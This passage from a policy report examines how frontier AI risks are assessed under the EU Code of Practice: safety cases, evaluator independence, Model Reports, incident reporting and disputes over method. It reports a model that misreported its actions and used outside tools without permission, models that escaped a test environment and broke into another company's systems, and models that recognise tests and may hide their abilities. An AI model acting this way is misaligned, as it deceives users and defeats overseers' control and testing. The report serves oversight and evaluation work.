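The resulting tier depends on estimates that can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but a reviewer can see which assumption to challenge. If a tier has no stated link to harm, a reviewer can check only whether the model has passed it.

### Safety cases

Once a model has reached a tier, the decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which developers cannot judge from a single score. They increasingly use a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides one main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

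The provider in the worked example, whose model had an adjusted score of 64%, might argue that releasing it will not make novices significantly more likely to carry out a biological attack:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters block almost all useful help | Attacks by specialists on the final version | A jailbreak that works on most requests |
| The company notices and closes new jailbreaks quickly | Response times in past incidents and drills | A jailbreak that circulates for weeks |
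| Attackers cannot easily steal the weights | Outside security tests | A successful intrusion |
| No other route gives novices the same help | Review of scenarios by a second team | A new product that bypasses the filters |

The last column matters because the Code requires a provider to report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A team writing its own safety case is also most tempted to leave out detail in this column.

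Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies this kind of argument to the risk that models used in high-stakes settings will carry out sabotage. Two of its eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment which is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. Anthropic supports the second claim with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It judges that two of these lines make such misalignment "unlikely" and that the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely".

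As with the factors in a risk estimate, correlation matters here, because several pieces of moderate evidence support a strong conclusion only if their errors are largely independent. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that recognised a test might hide both its abilities and its aims, which would weaken both claims. A reviewer should therefore look for assumptions that several claims share before checking any single claim in detail.

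Safety cases can also become exercises in persuasion, because the developer chooses the claims and gathers the evidence. Anthropic concedes that one organisation's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's. Safety cases are therefore more difficult to compare than checklists, though they are more flexible. A checklist goes out of date when attackers change their methods, but inspectors can agree on whether a company has followed it.

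### Testing tendencies as well as abilities

The main reason to look beyond capability tiers is that how a model tends to behave can also make it dangerous. In a study for the Joint Research Centre (the European Commission's science service), Vanschoren proposes a "dual-trigger" framework. One trigger is general ability, which capability benchmarks measure. The other is a tendency towards particular harms, which safety benchmarks measure by trying to provoke dangerous outputs or behaviour.

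The testing would have two stages. In the first, every general-purpose model would get a fairly cheap test of general ability and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models with low scores and no warning signs would generally need no further safety testing, unless they were meant for a sensitive use such as medical diagnosis. The others would get more demanding tests of specific risks in the second stage.

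Vanschoren's proposal, which is not the Commission's position, concerns which models should count as posing systemic risk and does not cover when a company may release one. It would include some models that a compute threshold misses. But it relies on tests that Vanschoren considers immature, especially for manipulation and loss of control, and developers could train their models to pass them. Vanschoren therefore suggests that experts update the tests about every six months and combine them with red-teaming.

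The same idea is useful in a release decision, and the Code allows it by letting providers include propensities in their tiers. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows why they should. The company planned to launch the model in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

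*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Neither of the two reasons is a dangerous ability of the kind covered by a tier for weapons or cyberattacks, so a framework based only on such tiers could have allowed the model's release.

A bad tendency also matters more in a more capable model. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 0.2% of tasks and its successor does so in 0.8%. At a million tasks a day, the number of daily cases rises from 2,000 to 8,000. If the successor can also finish longer tasks without supervision, each case may do more damage before anyone notices.

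The reported test compared the model with its predecessor. This is practical, but being no worse than the predecessor is enough only if the predecessor's risk was acceptable. Cancelling a release removes only the risks from public access. Under the Code, a provider that kept using the model internally would still have to judge the risk of that use acceptable.

### Can companies be trusted to set their own limits?

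Critics object that a limit means little if the company that sets it can also move it. Anthropic's policy is the best-documented example, partly because the company publishes its changes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 ended the unconditional commitment in February 2026, and the company revised the policy four more times in less than five months.

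Anthropic now promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Both promises cover only models that have passed its threshold for automating AI research. Reaching either of the weapons thresholds would not trigger them, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

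Anthropic's main defence is that risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its influence. The argument has some merit, but any company can make it, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic acknowledged when it changed the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. The Code's rule makes no exception for what competitors do.

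A better defence is that some early limits were wrong. In 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that reached a certain level of autonomous ability, because it had concluded that they were not needed at this level. In the same update, it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A company that could never correct a mistaken limit would waste effort on minor dangers and might be slow to add limits for new ones.

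The later history of that threshold shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change corrects a threshold or weakens it. Since July 2026, the threshold has not counted as crossed if AI progress is steady overall, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools restore it to normal, then AI has doubled the rate of progress but the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady rate does not show. This reasoning is coherent, but it also means that a model can do a very large share of a company's research without triggering the safeguards.

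Companies sometimes act against their commercial interests. OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. These decisions are evidence that voluntary limits sometimes constrain companies, but only weak evidence that they will do so when a company would lose its market position by delaying. Outsiders also rarely learn about the models that a stricter company would have held back.

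Internal checks help a little, but the people who carry them out all belong to, or were chosen through, the company's own governance. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The same two executives normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve it as well. The critics' central point also appears in Anthropic's policy, which says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

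Until such a body exists, a reviewer can test each change by applying the old limit to the newest model. If the model passes under both limits, the change has made no difference yet. If it passes only under the new limit, the company should have to show what it learned about the risk to justify the change, and whether it learned this before it saw the model's results.

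## Independent checks, reports and monitoring after release

Under the Code, the provider decides whether to release a model, but it must normally let independent evaluators test the model and must justify its decision to the AI Office in writing. Anyone judging an assessment should find out how much the evaluators could see and what they were free to publish.

### Outside evaluators under the Code

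Under the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, an independent external evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches conclusions free from the provider's control. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. If they need to see commercial secrets, they must agree to protect them.

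Both these evaluators and the provider's own staff test the model. The Code allows a provider to do without the evaluators if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, or if the provider searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

Outside evaluators must get adequate access, information, computing power and time on the same terms as the provider's own testers. For most risks, adequate time means at least 20 business days. To complete a search for evaluators and then a test of that length, a provider should open its call for applicants at least 40 business days, or eight weeks, before release. If a provider says it found no suitable evaluators, a reviewer should check when it started looking.

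The provider must not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission. Otherwise it could learn the questions and prepare its next model for them.

After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to the written reasoning of both where it exists. It may not retaliate against evaluators, for example by suing them or closing their accounts, as long as they follow rules such as not misusing users' data. It may not delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

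The Code's 30-day limit applies only to tests after release, so the evaluator's contract matters more for tests before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts for pre-release assessments. These contracts treated results from unreleased models as confidential and required OpenAI's written approval before any publication, a right that allows a company to withhold a finding indefinitely.

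### How to read a Model Report

A provider must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. It may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the provider must send its reasons for proceeding without delay. The report must contain:

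- a description of the model, its versions, its expected uses and the principles it is meant to follow;
- the reasons for judging the risks acceptable, including the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- an account of how the provider identified, modelled and estimated the risks;
- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
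- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out;
- the safeguards and their limitations, and the security measures;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any new technique that changes the wider risk.

A reader should start with the reasons for proceeding and look for the claim that matters most to the decision. Comparing the model's results with and without safeguards helps to identify that claim. If a model completes 62% of a set of weapons-planning tasks without safeguards and 3% with them, the decision depends almost entirely on the safeguards, so the reader should next examine the attempts to defeat them. If the figures are 6% and 3%, the decision depends on the model's lack of ability, so the reader should check how hard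 the testers tried to get the model to complete the tasks.

The conditions under which the reasons would fail should be observable. "If our safeguards become inadequate" only restates the conclusion, whereas the company's staff can check whether a jailbreak that works on most weapons questions has stayed open for more than seven days.

The random samples let a reader spot faults, such as when a model refused a task and the provider counted the refusal as inability. But five samples are too few to reliably reveal rarer faults. If a software bug spoiled one run in ten, five samples would include a spoiled run only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). It takes 29 samples to raise that chance to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a decision depends on one test.

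The provider has to include outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so the AI Office should ask whether the reports it receives are complete.

Most people will never see a Model Report. Providers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in an analysis of the Code that this significantly reduces public scrutiny.

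Some companies publish their own longer reports, and outside reviews of these can reveal disagreements that the overall conclusion hides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement matters because such a threshold is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low. After reviewing the same section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences.

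### Monitoring and updates after release

A Model Report records what the provider knew before release. After release, the provider has to look for evidence that the risks may have become unacceptable. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. A provider that uses the model in its own products must monitor it there too. Some evidence is available only to the provider, such as the hidden reasoning of a model whose weights it keeps private.

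A reviewer can compare the provider's monitoring with the conditions in its Model Report. Suppose the provider's reasons would no longer hold if a jailbreak went unfixed for a week. If its staff search the forums only once a month, they could miss this for weeks.

The provider must update the report when something materially undermines its reasons for proceeding. This could be a serious incident, a near miss, a new use of the model or a better test that casts doubt on the earlier results. If the provider makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

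The provider must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk. Giving the model new tools counts as a change, even if its weights stay the same.

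### Reporting serious incidents

The Code sets a deadline for the first report to the AI Office according to the type of harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
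| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. A provider that monitors its models badly will therefore learn of incidents and report them later without missing a deadline. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the provider's response. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that.

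An incident in July 2026 illustrates how little outsiders can learn from this process. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The five-day deadline applies to attacks of this kind, and it would have passed before 2 August, when the AI Office gained the power to demand documents and the Commission could begin to impose fines.

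OpenAI's public confirmation does not show whether or when the company reported to the AI Office. The Code does not require providers to publish their incident reports, so the public cannot use them to check whether a provider met its deadline. METR has published a brief investigation of how the models behaved in the incident, but no rule requires anyone to publish such an account.

### Evaluators inside the companies

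The July intrusion also strengthened the case for giving outsiders access before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in the argument because it was seeking this kind of role. The argument is still sound, because a test that starts after an incident cannot prevent it.

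In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was getting "employee-like" access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. The company supplies equipment and workspace and can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

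In September, OpenAI set out its own principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before publication. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to undermine human control, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

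| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Within an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
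| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Information from staff discussions needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether findings depended significantly on redacted information | How redactions or a refused confirmation limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

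*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms and METR's agreement with OpenAI. Under that agreement, METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and it should not count as the same kind of check as METR's.

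OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of that promise. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, since a model can cause harm before its release. Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will read them, but the public will not.

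Even if a company cannot veto a report, it can redact much of what readers need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

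Readers should look for such a statement before reading the findings. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that safety standards cannot develop if people must rely on opaque judgement. In the October assessment, METR considered much of the redacted evidence open to several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust METR's choice between them. Anthropic's reason for secrecy may be good, but the conclusions still deserve less confidence than they would if other experts could examine the evidence.

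### Access, pay and independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges believes the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

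Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is weak on the point that matters most to Gyges, because a bank supervisor's authority comes from the law and the bank cannot withdraw it.

Gyges is right about authority, but "no" is too strong a verdict on the evidence METR produces. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and disclosed how much the company had redacted. Both actions are evidence of independent judgement, though METR has not yet had to publish a finding that would force Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model.

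Pay is the easier problem to manage. In 2025, OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, never on condition of a particular result, and some declined. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The Code rules out financial dependence, but not all payment. An evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a developer can survive losing the contract, but one that gets 60% may not. A reviewer should therefore ask what share of the evaluator's income comes from the developer, as well as how large the fee is.

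An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company for access. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they can see more than the agreed material. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may also worry that the company will not invite it back. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. METR works with several of the leading developers and gives technical assistance to the AI Office, so the regulator may be getting advice from people who depend on those developers for access.

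Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and to report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A reviewer can ask every outside evaluator for the same record. If an evaluator reports no sign of deception but the company refused access to the model's written reasoning, the reviewer should treat the question of deception as still open.

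## Why there is no agreed method of assessment

Even evaluators with full access to a model have to choose how to test it, and competent teams choose differently. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean governments' AI safety institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results, which included two disagreements.

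On school mathematics problems, the scores differed by more than 5 points, and Singapore's was the lowest at 89.9%. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how their software read the model's answers and to limits on how much the model could write. After the teams made corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%, close to the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%.

On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 out of 100 when tested by the British team, 77.5 by the Singaporean team and 82.7 by the American team. No team had made a mistake, but the American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. The British score may be a better guide to what a casual user gets from the model, and the American score to what a determined user can get.

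Careful work can remove errors like those in the mathematics scores, along with broken test environments and misprinted tasks. In a later exercise, 4 of 10 attempts at one task failed because the instructions named a file that did not exist. But debugging would not have removed the difference in the reading scores, because the teams first had to agree on what to measure. For dangerous abilities, the Code settles this by requiring testers to match the skill of the misusers in their scenarios. It leaves many other choices of method open, and experts disagree on them.

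### What a score means

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability or tendency it is supposed to measure. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which a test partly failed this standard. The network's members gave two AI agents tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. In some tasks, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction.

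When the user's request was harmless, the agents behaved more safely in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that checked the Farsi results concluded that this was because the agents were worse at using the tools and at following Farsi instructions, including malicious ones, not because they were more careful. A developer that relied on the score alone would have mistaken this lack of ability for safety. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improve.

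Even a valid test of an ability is a weak proxy for harm. Jackson and colleagues treat benchmarks as evidence that an ability exists, not of how likely people are to use it or how much damage they would do. They want benchmarks that match particular risk scenarios. But researchers design most tests to be repeatable under controlled conditions, whereas a risk estimate depends on how attackers adapt and defenders respond.

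Seah and colleagues had to choose between realism and repeatability. Some existing tests use a language model to imitate the agent's tools, but the model gives different answers each time, so the institutes wrote fixed imitations by hand. This made the results easier to compare across languages but the tools less realistic. For example, agents kept trying common search commands that work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but the imitation of GitHub's search function did not accept them.

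Unrealistic tools also make it easier for a model to notice that it is in a test. Some recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards, report more signs of such recognition than before. If a model behaves well in every test it recognises, the tests understate how often it misbehaves:

true rate = measured rate / (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises that it is being tested. Its true rate of misbehaviour is 4% if it recognises half of the tests and 20% if it recognises 90% of them. Assessors can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down, so nobody knows what share of tests it recognises.

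Detecting a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because an agent that treats the test as a simulation may do things it would refuse to do elsewhere. One agent in the exercise agreed to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number, then added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. The institutes counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware of the simulation. Assessors therefore cannot correct for this awareness just by assuming that a model is more dangerous than its test results suggest.

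Benchmarks also become less useful as AI models improve. A benchmark is "saturated" when leading models answer almost every question correctly, so their scores no longer show which is more capable. The institutes that ran the 2024 exercise acknowledged that two of their three benchmarks were probably saturated. This did little harm because the exercise was about method, but it would matter in a risk estimate. In the nine cyber risk models by Murray and colleagues, the scale ends at an AI that reliably solves every task in the two benchmarks used. Two AI models at that level would get the same risk estimate even if one were far more capable. An assessor who switches to a harder benchmark has to ask the experts for new estimates, because the existing ones refer to the old tasks.

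### How much depends on the assessor's choices

The exercise that Seah and colleagues describe was the network's third, and the network published its first results in July 2025. It also had a cybersecurity part, for which the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The other two were the British and Australian institutes. They tested two openly available models on the 40 Cybench puzzles and on 79 easier tasks from a benchmark called InterCode, with ten attempts at each task. They then changed one setting at a time:

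- the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is;
- the number of tokens that the model could use;
- the instructions to the agent;
- the tools available to it.

The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any of these settings. Changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. A higher temperature made one model worse and had little effect on the other. (The exercise's own summary of its findings appears to swap the two models.)

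If a company defines a risk tier as a score, such as "60% on hacking tasks", the tier has no fixed meaning until the company specifies the tasks, because models score lower on harder ones.

Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. In tests by Lyptus Research, however, GPT-5.3 Codex did much better with a larger budget. A budget large enough for one model may therefore understate what the next one can do. Seah and colleagues recommend checking whether the budget is large enough with a comparable model before each full test.

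Grading was another source of disagreement. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour in the fraud and leakage tasks, and their verdicts differed from those of human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, human graders counted this as a failure, but an AI grader sometimes counted it as a pass. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

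The type of task may matter as much as the grader. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2025) describes the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in conversations in different languages. The best results were around 99% safe. In the agent tasks of the third exercise, the best results for any model and type of risk were only 60% to 70%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but good behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to how a model behaves as an agent.

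The network adopted its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in late 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the United States did not take part in the third exercise, and its search found no later one. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network has since completed its first guidance on best practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, bringing out a model's abilities and finding bugs. Members still list some basic questions as open, such as how to test whole AI systems instead of models and how much evaluators should disclose.

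Emmerson and colleagues show how an assessor's choices can change a ranking. Their EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, from September 2026, rates 18 models. Rewording the test items changed a model's average safety score by no more than 3.5 points. Compared with the original items, agentic versions, which place the same request in a simulated setting, raised the scores of seven models by up to 8 points and lowered those of the other eleven by up to 21 points.

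| Safety score out of 100 | Original items | Reworded | Agentic | Average of altered versions | Least safe response to each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 79 | 88 | 84 | 65 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81 | 80 | 64 | 72 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74 | 73 | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | 69 | 52 | 60 | 31 |

Qwen 3.7 Flash scores slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the original items but 24 points lower on the agentic versions. Qwen and the much older Llama model have the same average on the altered versions, but Llama scores 13 points lower when only the least safe response to each item counts.

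The researchers did not establish why the agentic versions had such different effects. The added context may make some models more likely to detect a harmful purpose and others more likely to treat it as legitimate. Some of the difference may also come from changes to the items, since a human checker judged that 3 of 8 sampled agentic versions of the weapons items no longer tested the original harm.

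Visitors to the index's website can also choose how much a model's general ability should count against it. With a safety score s, an ability score c and a weight w between 0 and 1, the formula is:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose one hypothetical model has a safety score of 85 and an ability score of 60, and another has 70 and 20. At w = 0, only safety counts, and the more capable model scores higher, by 85 to 70. At w = 0.5, ability also counts against a model, and the more capable one scores lower, by 58 to 75. The test results do not determine the right weight, which depends on how much more harm a capable model can do when it misbehaves.

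Readers can easily miss the effect of such choices. Of the 21 people who tried the index, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

An insurer can compare its flood model with records of past floods, but no such records exist for a pandemic caused with the help of AI. None has happened, and the purpose of estimating the risk is to help prevent one. Jackson and colleagues call this a fundamental problem for the field and do not claim to have solved it.

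The absence of catastrophes is also weak evidence for choosing between risk estimates. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% likely under the first estimate and 99% likely under the second, so they would only slightly favour the second. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour the second by 20 to 1, and AI will change too much in that time for the comparison to be meaningful.

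Researchers cannot easily settle which type of risk model to use, because they have no outcomes to check the models against. Fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and other structures make different assumptions about how harm unfolds and how to combine evidence. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which structure suits which risk. If two teams model the same scenario with different structures, their results are difficult to compare. An assessor has to choose the structure before estimating any numbers, and it is hard to change later.

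One partial check is sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor changes one input at a time and recalculates the result. In the invented ransomware example, the expected harm with AI was $302.4 million a year. If the number of criminals could be anything from 250 to 400, the harm ranges from $252 million to about $403 million. If the chance of a successful attack could be anything from 5% to 50%, the harm ranges from $72 million to $720 million. The chance of success adds more uncertainty to the estimate, so the assessor should study it next rather than the number of criminals.

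A related check uses Shapley values, which divide a result among its inputs. Each input's share is the average difference it makes across every possible sequence of adding the inputs. If the inputs have the same ranking of importance whichever expert's estimates are used, the model is at least stable. Neither check can detect a route to harm that the model leaves out.

In backtesting, the assessor applies the model to a past period and compares its output with what happened. This is possible for ransomware and other frequent crimes, although participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper warned that sources differ widely on the damage. If one source puts a year's losses at $200 million and another at $900 million, a model's estimate of $400 million is either double the true figure or less than half of it, depending on which source is right. Success with ordinary incidents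 is also weak evidence that the model will work for extreme ones, which may depend on different attackers and weaknesses.

An assessor can also check part of a model against an experiment. If the model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing the laboratory steps, an uplift study can test that assumption. But the study has to be large, because the trial by Hong and colleagues could not rule out either a doubling or a fall in the success rate.

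Comparing several models of the same risk shows which assumptions matter most, because the models' estimates will differ where those assumptions differ. Weather forecasters also average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI assessors have no record of predicted catastrophes for calculating such weights, so they would have to rely on judgement. Similar estimates are also weaker evidence if the models share the same benchmarks and experts. The nine experts in the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues disagreed widely about quantities, so two models that each relied on a few of them might produce similar or different estimates largely by chance.

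Jackson and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to list every assumption in the risk model, with the evidence for it and the assessor's confidence in it. When a new AI model or type of attack appears, the assessor can then see which estimates need revision. Participants in the workshop did not agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally preferred to do so after such events and not only on fixed dates.

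### What the law asks for

The AI Act does not resolve these disagreements. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which can be calculated in several ways. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) discusses how this definition applies to AI systems, but the same definition covers general-purpose models.

One ambiguity is whether the probability of harm is per conversation or per year, since a provider could truthfully report either. If one conversation in 100 million contributes to a serious harm, and users have a million conversations a day, the probability of harm is 0.000001% per conversation but about 97% per year.

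The word "combination" is ambiguous too. If it means multiplying probability by severity, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing €100 billion comes to €1 million and a 50% chance of losing €4 million comes to €2 million, so the smaller loss ranks as the more serious risk. An assessor who looks at severity first, and estimates probabilities only for losses above €1 billion, would examine the larger loss and ignore the smaller one. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act's rules for AI systems imply this severity-first approach.

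Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation makes their risk look smallest. For instance, a company that estimates probabilities only from recorded events has a reason to record as little as possible, because any event missing from its data gets a probability of zero. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make a convenient choice easier to notice, though it would not produce one right answer.

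The Code sets its standard for methods with the term "state of the art", which the European Commission's text defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice". Best practice means what providers of these models accept as the best ways to assess and mitigate the risks. A provider therefore has to improve on the methods its competitors consider best, by an unspecified amount. The requirement rises as providers generally accept better methods, and stays low if they are all slow to accept them.

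The definitions would be easier to apply if experts agreed on best practice. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported no consensus on best practice or the state of the art in modelling AI risks. Their workshop with 22 experts covered cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and parts of loss of control. It did not cover manipulation, for which Vanschoren considers even the tests immature.

The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that neither the Act nor the Code establishes who must help determine the state of the art or how to settle competing claims about it. For example, one provider might build a detailed event chain from language models' estimates while another uses a simple risk matrix but runs a large uplift study, and each could claim to be ahead of the other. The Future Society proposes treating the state of the art as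 the product of a process that involves the wider expert community, not only providers.

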